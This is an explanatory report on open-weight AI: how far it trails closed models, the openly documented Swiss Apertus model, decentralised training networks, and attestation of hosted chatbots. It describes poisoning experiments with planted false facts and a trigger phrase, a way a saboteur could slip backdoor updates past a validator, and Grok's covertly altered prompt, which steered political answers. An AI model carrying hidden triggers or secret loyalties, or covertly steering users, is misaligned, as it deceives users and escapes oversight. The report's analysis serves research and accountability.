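The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures how many months an open model trails the first closed model with the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag was almost ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to 3.4 months by June 2026 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, then the best open model. Kimi K3 followed in July and came third on the same index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The Interconnects newsletter article *Kimi K3* described the model as clearly the strongest open model released up to then.

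Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap using its own index of general AI capability. In May it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

Results also depend on whether developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions already on the web. A three-month gap based largely on public tests may therefore understate how far behind open models are.

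### A release nobody can withdraw

A small gap helps people who want independence but makes computer networks harder to defend. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, a non-profit group. The model refused none of the tasks it received in offensive cybersecurity or in biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses, so its makers had apparently built in few refusals for anyone to remove.

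Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026, in its collection of findings *Open-weight models*, that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws without sending confidential code to another company. But they have to get the repair to every user, because attackers can target anyone who has not installed it.

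A company that hosts a model can close accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model when it discovers this kind of misuse. Moonshot and Zhipu can do this on their own services, but not for copies running on other people's machines. Testing before release helps, but users may later combine a model with better tools or train it further, so the developer has to judge in advance what the weights could eventually do.

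Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). It warned that defenders now have less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Until open models catch up, a closed model's developer can watch for new kinds of attack and warn the people at risk. Once they do, anyone who can afford the hardware can run a similar model without that monitoring.

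## Apertus, a public model with open training data

Perplexity could change R1's answers, but without access to DeepSeek's training data. Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions first released on 2 September 2025, comes with its weights, its training code and the scripts needed to rebuild its training data. Outsiders can therefore check far more of it than of R1 or ChatGPT, although its public funding makes it an unlikely candidate for independence from the state.

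### How the Swiss team built it

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) under the Swiss AI Initiative. CSCS supported the work with a grant and trained Apertus on Alps, its public supercomputer in Lugano, which has 10,752 AI chips. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes two models, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English.

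Web publishers can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what not to collect. Developers who respect these files usually apply only the version in force when they collected a page. The Swiss team checked the January 2025 files of up to two million of the largest web domains and deleted any pages those files closed to AI crawlers, including pages collected as early as 2013. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text. The team kept pages from sites whose files were unavailable.

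Honouring these objections may have had a political side effect. Many independent broadcasters have opted out, and the team applied recent objections to old pages, so it may have deleted independent journalism that earlier crawls still contained. Anyone who rebuilds the data can check whether this happened.

The team also collected Swiss parliamentary debates and court decisions, but left them out of pre-training to keep it "as neutral as possible". They did include European Parliament proceedings as translation material. Russian and Mandarin are the two largest languages in the multilingual web collection, with 13.3% and 12.7% of its documents, but the technical report describes no filter for foreign state media. If the Mandarin part contains state-coordinated text at the 1.64% rate that Waight and colleagues found in another collection, it would have included about 9.5 million such documents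 before the team's quality filters.

On 24 July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5. According to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), the team trained the smaller model on another 4 trillion tokens and the larger one on another 2 trillion. The new version accepts images and can reason before it answers. The team still publishes the weights, data and code, and released a technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), in October.

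### What outsiders can check

A critic who suspects that state media influenced Apertus can search its training text for known state wording and count the matches. If only the model's weights were public, the critic would have to infer the influence from its answers. The critic can also test the filters used on the training data. One filter removed the 5% of documents with the highest "toxicity" scores in each of nine languages, including Chinese. Those scores take violence into account, so the filter might also discard reports of massacres. The team published the filter, so a historian could check this by running such reports through it.

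Publishing the training data also lets outsiders see what the developers planted in it. For research on data poisoning, the team inserted false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each false fact, and conversations meant to teach the model to reply in German after a trigger phrase. Someone with only the weights would have had little chance of finding either.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, also publishes the training data of its OLMo models. In April 2025 it added a tool called OLMoTrace, which finds the longer passages of an OLMo answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the user the source documents within seconds. If a sentence about a government sounds suspiciously official, the user can check whether the same wording appears in a document from a ministry's website. But a match does not prove that the document caused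 the answer, since the model may have learned the same claim from paraphrases. The Apertus team lists separate papers on indexing its training data and attributing answers to that data.

Word matching is likely to find less in Apertus because the team trained it not to recite. Ordinary pre-training adds up a penalty for every token, but Apertus's version skips about 2% of them:

−(1/|G|) Σ Gₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

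Here Gₜ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. The 50-token window at each position determines whether the token is skipped, so the same tokens are skipped in every copy of a passage and the model is never trained to predict them. Hernández-Cano and colleagues inserted passages from old books up to 128 times, and the model reproduced them no better than passages it had never seen.

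The method did not work for the Bible, Shakespeare or the American Constitution. Copies of these on the web differ slightly, for example in their line breaks, so the gaps fall in different places and one copy supplies the words missing from another. The method could fail in the same way for news that a state scripts and many sites reprint with small changes.

Apertus also comes with intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Outsiders who study refusals can use them to compare the model before and after a change, which they can rarely do with other models. A researcher can give the same unfinished sentence about a government to a series of checkpoints and see when a slant appears. If the slant is already there at the end of pre-training, it probably comes from the pre-training text. If it appears only in the finished chatbot, the researcher can look for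 the source in the published post-training examples.

### The price of leaving a source out

The most convincing test of a source's influence is to train the model again without it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the main training run of the 70-billion-weight model took around 6 million GPU hours, not counting failures and other overheads. They estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU hours, and use 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, it would cost nearly $18 million, which few critics could pay to test a suspicion about one newspaper.

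A smaller test is affordable, at around $5,000 for a pair of runs with and without a source. To compare possible data mixtures, the team took a model with 1.5 billion weights and trained it on 100 billion more tokens for each mixture. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, so a run of that size needs about 1,300 GPU hours.

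Even a small experiment of this kind would provide new evidence about state media. However, a model that small contains little information about most governments, and its earlier training would still include text from the suspect source unless the researcher trained it from scratch.

### How the team chose the model's values

The team wrote the Swiss AI Charter, since renamed the Apertus Charter, to guide the model's answers to contested questions. Its 11 articles draw on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Most are hard to object to, for example that the model should be accurate, admit uncertainty and refuse to help with violence. The team asked 163 Swiss residents, recruited through an online panel and a university laboratory, whether chatbots should follow each article. Among those who passed an attention check and had an opinion, average agreement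 was 97.3%.

The survey shows that the articles are popular in the abstract, but respondents did not judge any answers about immigration or abortion. Some clauses are more political than they look. Under the article on collective decisions, the model should "encourage steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". This passes the test of reversing the politics, because it applies equally to radicals of the left and right, but it favours existing arrangements. That may seem reasonable to a Swiss voter but not to a dissident in a dictatorship who uses the model in one of the other 1,800 languages.

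The Charter entered the model mainly through the last stage of post-training:

1. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, sorted the prompts and labelled those whose answers depend on ideology as controversial. It agreed with human volunteers on 73% of a test set, though the volunteers often disagreed with each other. With prompts from two other collections, the controversial set came to 72,698.
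2. Several Llama and Qwen models wrote answers to the controversial prompts, some in the role of invented people with varied backgrounds and one in a role based on the Charter. Apertus wrote ten answers of its own to each prompt.
3. Qwen3-32B read the Charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9, then compared the best five in pairs.
4. The team trained Apertus to prefer the answers with high rewards, where an answer's reward is the share of Apertus's own ten answers that scored no higher.

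The choice of judge is the weakest part of this design. The judge, Qwen3, is one of the Chinese models that often give false answers about subjects such as Tiananmen. It may therefore prefer an evasive answer about Taiwan to a frank one. Even a slight preference could matter, because the reward depends only on the order of the scores. An answer that scores just above all ten of Apertus's own answers gets the full reward.

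Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the judge by making good answers progressively worse with wrong dates, bad logic and spelling mistakes, and checking that the scores fell. They did not test it with political slant. Any political bias in the judge may have had little effect, since the Charter requires verified facts and most of the controversial prompts probably have nothing to do with China. Still, a project meant to reduce dependence on foreign models used one to grade its answers on the most sensitive subjects. The public knows this only because the team published its method, and anyone can now score the same answers with a different judge.

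The benchmarks in the technical report do not measure how Apertus describes governments, parties or disputed territories. The closest is BBQ, a set of questions designed to draw out social stereotypes, on which the larger Apertus scored 67.4%, below OLMo 2 (76.6%) and Qwen3-32B (78.4%). *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that Apertus reproduces biases found in large commercial systems. Open data lets people look for the source of such biases but does not remove them.

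### Public money and editorial control

Swisscom (2025), the project's industrial partner, quotes Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, on the aim of a "trustworthy, sovereign, and inclusive" model. "Sovereign" here means that Switzerland need not rely on American or Chinese companies, not that the model is independent of the Swiss federal government, which finances both universities, appoints their presidents and owns most of Swisscom.

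A government can pay for a model without choosing its answers. The technical report describes researchers rather than officials selecting the data and writing the Charter, and it mentions no government approval of either. Swiss law protects academic freedom and gives the two universities autonomy, so a minister who wanted a different answer about Swiss banks and Nazi gold, for example, would have no obvious power to order one.

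Pressure is more likely to come through the budget. A team that needs another grant of computing time may avoid annoying the people who award it, even if no one sends it instructions. University autonomy does little to prevent this kind of caution. Publication helps more, because anyone can compare the data scripts and the Charter between releases and ask why a source or a clause disappeared. It would help further if the team also published any requests it received from officials, as the Oversight Board wants companies to do.

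The Apache 2.0 licence protects users even if the other safeguards fail, because it lets anyone keep using an old version of the model, retrain it or replace the Charter with other principles. A local company has adapted the smaller model for the canton of Ticino, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus on its own equipment to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves (CSCS, 2026). Because Bajour hosts this copy itself, officials who disliked the results could not switch it off.

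In China, by contrast, a research institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China built a language model from the agency's own collections of text, including one on Xi Jinping's political philosophy, the Financial Times reported in May 2024. The state's role there went beyond funding, because its censor chose the training data.

State ownership is a less useful guide to whether a government controls what a model says. The Russian chatbot GigaChat belongs to Sberbank, which the Russian state controls, while YandexGPT comes from a private company, yet both give canned replies to political questions. Both companies operate under the same government, which probably matters more than who owns them.

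### What the openness costs in performance

Apertus was well behind the best open-weight models when it appeared. These are some of the technical report's scores for the chatbot versions, as percentages:

| Model | Exam questions in English (MMLU) | The same kind of test in 15 languages | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, 70 billion weights | 69.6 | 62.7 | 30.8 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 77.9 | 61.3 | 44.3 |
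| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 87.5 | 77.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 86.6 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

OLMo 2 did better than Apertus in English with fewer than half as many weights, while Apertus did slightly better across languages. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024, and Kimi K3 and the leading closed models have since far surpassed them. CSCS quotes Imanol Schlag, another of the project's leaders, as saying that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". Ibrahim (2026), in *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness.

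The team's legal standards explain part of the gap. When the team removed post-training examples whose licences did not clearly allow reuse, in a trial with the smaller model, the model's score on the English exam questions fell from 54% to 39%, though several other scores hardly changed. The team had also not yet used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which had made rival models better at mathematics and coding.

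A weaker model is also less dangerous to release. Hernández-Cano and colleagues assumed that users could remove the model's refusals, so they bypassed the refusals and tested whether it would help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It gave fragments of instructions, but nothing more useful than what people could quickly find elsewhere. This result applies only to the version they tested.

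The team wants to train larger models and expects to release Apertus 2 within months. Each new version needs time on Alps, which researchers in other fields also use, so the people who allocate that time help decide how far a public model can catch up.

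## Training a model on computers with many owners

Apertus depends on a single public supercomputer. In decentralised training, many owners train one model together on machines in different places, connected over the ordinary internet. To stop such a run, a government might have to reach many people in several countries instead of one university or company.

### Why training usually needs one data centre

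At each step of ordinary training, every chip calculates a gradient from some text, which is a list of the small changes to the weights that would improve the model's predictions of that text. The chips then average their gradients and all make the same change to their weights before the next step. The chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

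A gradient contains one number for every weight, so these exchanges are very large. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) states that large-scale training assumes connections that carry hundreds of gigabits a second with delays of a few millionths of a second. An internet connection carries perhaps a thousandth as much, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The chips also have to wait for each other, so one failure can stop all of them. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The owner of a data centre can keep spare machines ready, but someone training a model on computers in other people's homes does not have that control.

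*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes buildings full of AI chips as an attractive means of control for regulators because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Officials can refuse a site electricity, delay its chip deliveries or order its owner to stop training, whether they want to prevent a dangerous model or one that criticises them.

### The DiLoCo method

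Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that needs far fewer exchanges. The name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site i trains its copy alone for H steps and ends up with slightly different weights, θᵢ.
3. Each site sends the change in its weights, and the network averages the changes from all k sites: Δ = (1/k) Σ (θ − θᵢ).
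4. An outer optimiser, which is a rule for applying the averaged change, updates the shared model. The simplest rule, with a step size α, is θ′ = θ − αΔ.
5. Every site replaces its copy with θ′ and starts the next round.

If α is 1, the new weights are the average of the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, an outer optimiser that also carries forward part of the change from earlier rounds.

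DiLoCo was tested on a model with 150 million weights, trained at eight sites that exchanged their changes to the weights every 500 steps. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02 with 128 exchanges, while ordinary training on the same amount of text reached 15.30 with 64,000. Giving each site a different kind of text made little difference to the final result. The largest model in these experiments had only 400 million weights, far fewer than a useful chatbot has.

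### How long the exchanges take

Ten billion weights at two bytes each take up 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. Sending them once over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes almost 27 minutes.

That is tolerable only if the sites train for long enough between exchanges. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that INTELLECT-1, a model of this size from the company Prime Intellect, took about 38 minutes to train for 100 steps, or about 23 seconds a step. If the sites exchanged full updates after every step, their chips would spend nearly 99% of the time waiting.

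Compression reduces the waiting further. Lidin and colleagues divide the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and send only the 64 largest in each block. Each number takes 14 bits, 2 for a rough value and 12 for its position in the block. For ten billion weights, one update comes to

10,000,000,000 × (64 / 4,096) × 14 bits ≈ 2.2 gigabits

which takes 22 seconds to send. Each site stores most of what it did not send and adds it to its next update, so small changes still count if they keep recurring.

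| Exchange | Training between exchanges | Sending | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, uncompressed | 23 seconds | 1,600 seconds | 1.4% |
| Every 500 steps, uncompressed | 3.2 hours | 1,600 seconds | 88% |
| Every 500 steps, compressed | 3.2 hours | 22 seconds | 99.8% |
| Every 30 steps, compressed | 11 minutes | 22 seconds | 97% |

These figures leave out the time each site needs to download the result. The problem also gets worse as models get larger. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights over typical home connections, with a full exchange at every step, would take 5,000 years.

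Exchanging less often makes the model slightly worse. In Douillard and colleagues' experiments, perplexity was 2.9% higher with an exchange every 1,000 steps than with one every 50. Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI infers from later research that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as a single data centre for the same result. The second figure is a long extrapolation from small experiments.

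In DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model, so ordinary home computers cannot help train a large one. Agora, a system from Pluralis Research, avoids this by splitting the model into consecutive parts. A coordinating program sends each piece of text through one machine per part, passing each machine's results to the next. Several machines hold copies of each part, so the program can give more work to the fast ones and skip any that fail. Larger models suit this arrangement better. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between parts but quadruples the computation within them, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

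### The main runs

The runs differ in who could take part:

| Run | Weights | Training text | Machines | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 sites with 112 H100 chips in total | Approved participants |
| Consilience, Nous Research (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nous's Psyche network | Approved participants |
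| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 sites at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer chips, and some of Pluralis's own | Anyone with a fast enough connection, but not for the first and last parts |

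Prime Intellect trained its later INTELLECT models differently. For INTELLECT-2, the company used reinforcement learning to improve an existing model, QwQ-32B. More than 800 machines took part. Most of the work was writing trial answers, which the company's system scored and used to adjust the weights. This suits slow connections because a machine can keep writing answers with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. INTELLECT-3 was a larger project of the same kind, but according to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect ran it centrally. It is therefore evidence that the training method works, but it doesn't show that scattered owners can carry it out at that size.

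Covenant-72B was the first of these models to do well on standard tests. It answered 67.1% of MMLU exam questions correctly, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the usual way on almost twice as much text. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and an early version of Consilience scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Covenant-72B did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues note that differences in the training text make the comparison uneven. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* says Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

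The sites training Covenant-72B worked for 20 minutes at a time and then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates, so their chips were in use about 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, the figure was 82%, although that model was a seventh of the size. At least 70 different participants contributed to Covenant-72B, with an average of about 17 in each round.

Pluralis-8B is a smaller model, but its training showed that people with much cheaper hardware can help train a model. During the 40-day run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a central cluster would have. The finished model predicted text almost as well as one Pluralis trained centrally for comparison.

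### How far behind the leading models they are

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth of the computation behind leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For Covenant-72B, which finished after that estimate, this gives

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

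The earlier runs used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B fell within this range, and Pluralis-8B used less than half as many operations as the smallest earlier run. The larger Apertus model, which is well behind the leading models, took about 13 times as many operations as Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI found that decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the largest conventional runs grew fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. But the early growth started from almost nothing, and the two 2026 runs fall well short of the trend.

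Someone also has to supply the chips for a decentralised network. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, is the largest network of this kind so far. At its peak it had enough computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days, though not all of its volunteers' machines would have suited the task. Bitcoin's network has attracted about $30 billion of equipment by paying its participants, and that much money could buy a data centre able to train a leading model. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but will probably not match the leading companies this decade.

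*Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 another team announced plans for a training run the following month for a model with a trillion weights, about 14 times as many as Covenant-72B. The number of weights alone does not determine how good a model is or how much computation it needs.

For now, someone who wants a strong model without a government's restrictions will do better to retrain an existing open-weight model, as Perplexity did with R1. Training from scratch on scattered machines would matter more if developers stopped publishing their weights, or if governments closed data centres to anyone without a licence.

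### Participants who cheat

A participant may send random numbers to collect a reward without doing the work, or try to damage the model. Early organisers dealt with this by choosing their volunteers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a run in which the organisers approved each participant and assumed that their calculations were correct. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience also used lists of approved participants. A list keeps out most cheats, but whoever controls it can exclude anyone, and a government can demand to see it.

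Covenant AI let strangers join and checked their work with a system called Gauntlet. A validator measures how well the model predicts a small batch of text, applies one participant's update, and measures again. A genuine update should improve the prediction, especially on the text the system assigned to that participant. If it helps more on randomly chosen text, the participant may have copied someone else's update, so the system gives them a negative score. Testing everyone in every round would take too much computation, so the validator tests a few participants at a time and keeps a running ranking.

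The validator then selects at most 20 updates for the average and rescales them so that a participant cannot dominate the result by sending unusually large numbers. In a typical round, about 24 participants submitted updates, and about 17 of those were applied to the model.

Gauntlet is better at catching laziness than sabotage. A participant could train honestly on the assigned text, add documents with a trigger phrase like those in Anthropic's poisoning experiments, and send an update that still improved the model's predictions of ordinary text. Averaging it with other participants' updates would weaken the planted behaviour, but a saboteur could repeat the attempt over many rounds. A state agency that owned or rented eight suitable chips could join on the same terms as anyone else.

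Pluralis relied more on controlling the run itself. A gatekeeper program checked the software of each machine that tried to join, and only Pluralis's machines calculated the averages. A contributor's machine removed itself from the run if it repeatedly failed to take part in the averaging, because its weights would otherwise drift away from those of the other machines.

### Who still makes the decisions

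Participants in Covenant-72B supplied computing power but did not choose what the model learned. Lidin and colleagues, most of whom work at Covenant AI, selected the web text, divided it into shares and put them online for participants to download. They changed the training schedule when fewer people took part than planned, and again when progress slowed. They also did the post-training themselves, outside the network, so a government that wanted Covenant's chatbot to avoid a subject would have needed to persuade only one company. Any state-coordinated text in the web collection would affect the model just as it would affect one trained in a data centre.

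Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized", because it required machines that Pluralis controlled. The company decided which machines could join, ran the first and last parts of the model, and saved copies of the weights.

Pluralis intends that no participant should hold a complete model. In this run, the company's machines held the first and last parts and saved copies of the parts in between to cloud storage, so Pluralis could presumably have assembled the whole model. A later version is supposed to make it impossible to extract usable weights from the network. The purpose is partly commercial, since contributors could then charge for access to a model that nobody can copy. The design would also prevent police from seizing the whole model by raiding one contributor. But users would lose the protection that R1's users had, because they could not download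 and retrain the model. They would depend on the network to keep running it and on whoever set its rules.

Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a network that uses a blockchain, a shared public ledger, to coordinate participants and reward them with a digital currency called TAO. In April 2026, soon after the model's release, Covenant AI left the network. The company's founder, Sam Dare, wrote that Bittensor's promise to have no single controller "is a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. The company alleged that Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, still had authority over the network. Dare had reason to blame Bittensor because he was in a dispute with it, but a month earlier his company had presented it as a network where participants did not need to trust each other.

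BlockEden.xyz describes a proposed remedy that would penalise operators who suddenly sell their holdings, and notes that it would give more power to people who commit their money for long periods. A few people can still control the rules of a blockchain that records every contribution publicly.

### What a government can still reach

Training on scattered machines still requires chips. Each Covenant-72B site had at least eight B200s, data-centre chips from the American company Nvidia, and export controls can keep such chips out of a country. Consumer graphics cards are much harder to control because millions of people own them to play games. They are also weaker. The Pluralis-8B run mostly used consumer cards and performed about a twentieth as many operations as the Covenant-72B run.

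Twenty sites with eight chips each use too little electricity to attract much attention, but a training run as large as those of the leading companies would be noticeable even if its owners split it across many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, each of which would need about as much power as a large aluminium smelter. A company might split a run this way because no single place can supply enough electricity. A government would then have more sites to inspect but would still be dealing with only one owner.

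Online services are another weak point. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged every update through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company. If a court had ordered Cloudflare to close those accounts, the run would have stopped until the organisers found another service. Pluralis-8B relied on a single gatekeeper program, which officials could have asked Pluralis to switch off.

Payments also depend on regulated businesses. Participants who earn TAO generally have to exchange it for ordinary money to pay for chips and electricity, and governments can regulate the exchanges or forbid banks from dealing with them. In April 2026 the investment company Grayscale filed an amended application for a Bittensor fund on an American stock exchange. The fund could bring in more money, but American regulators would have to approve it.

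The people who organise these runs are easy to find, because they publish papers under their own names and raise money in public. A government can threaten to prosecute them or offer them a subsidy. It can also order download sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts Covenant-72B, to remove a model, though this won't remove copies people have already downloaded.

It is harder for a government to control a training run by putting pressure on individual participants. Covenant-72B usually had more participants than it needed, so losing one machine made no difference, and newcomers could replace people who left. A country that arrested all its own participants would not have stopped those abroad. This protection works best against a government that has no power over the organisers, their suppliers or most of the participants. It would have helped Covenant AI more against Turkey, for example, than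 against the United States.

### Rules that depend on large data centres

Many proposals for monitoring powerful AI assume that developers need large data centres. Epoch AI warns that governments might struggle to keep up if developers no longer needed them. Inspectors could not visit thousands of private machines, and if the network had no central operator, a government would have nobody it could order to shut it down.

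The best reply is that these training runs are still small. A model trained with a thousandth of the computation that the leading developers use is unlikely to be the first with a dangerous new ability, and its organisers are still subject to the law. Governments can monitor how quickly the networks grow and change the rules if the networks begin to catch up with those developers.

That reply is less convincing for models that are dangerous but not the most advanced. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a given ability takes less computation every year. Epoch AI expects decentralised models to trail the leading models by less than the difference in computation suggests, and concludes that decentralised models limit what governments can achieve by regulating large data centres.

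A network can also skip most of the work by starting from someone else's weights. INTELLECT-2's 800 machines improved an existing model, and a group that wanted better help with cyberattacks could start with a much stronger one, such as Kimi K3. A rule that applied only to large pre-training runs would not cover that group.

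## Checking which model and instructions a hosted chatbot runs

Users of a hosted chatbot usually cannot tell which weights and system prompt it uses. In 2025, unannounced changes to xAI's chatbot Grok showed that people inside a company can steer a chatbot politically as easily as a government can.

### Grok's altered instructions

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers posts on X. For several hours, Grok wrote about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed because the statements were unrelated to their questions, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*.

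xAI called the change unauthorised and stated that it had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (quoted by IT-Online). The company did not name the person responsible, who had got around its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk, the company's owner, or President Trump of spreading misinformation.

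xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public website for computer code. It also promised to stop employees from changing them without review and to have staff watch for bad answers around the clock. Within days Grok was questioning the death toll of the Holocaust, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same change was to blame.

The May change came to light because it affected Grok's answers to questions that were not about South Africa. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, many users would have taken the answers for Grok's usual view, and nothing in them would have shown who had asked for the change. By contrast, the Turkish orders against Grok's posts left court records.

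Publishing Grok's prompts helped. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, outsiders could read that xAI had recently told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. xAI then removed that instruction. But readers have to trust xAI that the published prompt is the one in use.

Chatbots also sometimes behave in ways their prompts don't mention. In the same month, Grok 4 looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who made it. If that is right, reading the prompt would not have revealed the behaviour.

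### What the companies' published standards promise

OpenAI and Anthropic publish much longer documents on how their models should behave, and use them in training. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the model to have no agenda of its own and to take an objective point of view by default. On contested questions, the model should present the main positions and give more weight to those with better evidence. The Model Spec also rules out using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life.

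In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed, to prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political questions. It also tells Claude not to help anyone, including governments and Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

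Critics can hold a company to such documents. If a model writes flyers against some presidents and refuses to write them against others, a user can point to the company's promise of even-handedness. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny, market pressure and regulation may be able to deal with a loyalty that a company writes into its published standard, but a secret loyalty escapes all three.

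A published standard does not prove what the company trained the model to do. Training on the standard makes the behaviour it describes more likely but does not guarantee it, and the company could also train the model on examples that contradict the standard. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so a specialised version for a government may follow different rules. The Apertus team published the post-training examples it used to teach the model its Charter, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs secret.

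### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a user check which software a server is running. It relies on measurements, which are short numbers calculated from a file so that changing a single word of the file changes the number.

Apple has used attestation since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone's own models. Its main purpose is to keep those requests private. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process:

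1. Apple enters the measurements of each software release in a public log. It can add entries to the log but cannot remove one without detection.
2. When a server starts, its protected hardware lets only software that Apple has signed run, and measures that software.
3. The server presents the measurements with a signature from a key tied to its own chip. Apple issues a certificate for that key after inspecting the hardware.
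4. The user's device checks the certificate and looks for the measurements in the log.
5. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. If they do not, it sends nothing.

A chatbot company could include the weights, the system prompt and the output filter in the measured software. The change to Grok in May 2025 would then have altered the measurement, and users' apps would have refused to connect unless the person who made the change had entered the new version in a log, which would have kept a permanent record of it. Attestation would also have exposed the difference between the version of R1 1776 that Perplexity tested and the compressed one it served to the public.

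Apple's design also makes it hard to treat one person differently. The request carries no identifying information, and another company relays it so that Apple's servers never receive the user's internet address. An official who wanted a particular journalist to get a different model would have trouble picking out the journalist's requests.

Apple publishes the software behind each log entry within 90 days, or sooner if an update replaces it. Researchers might therefore not see a politically slanted instruction until weeks after it took effect, which could be too late if somebody added it just before an election.

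Attestation proves that a service uses particular weights and a particular prompt, but not that the weights are unbiased. An attested copy of DeepSeek-R1 would give the same account of Taiwan as any other copy, though the user would know for certain where the account came from. Attestation also does not cover web search results, which come from outside the protected server.

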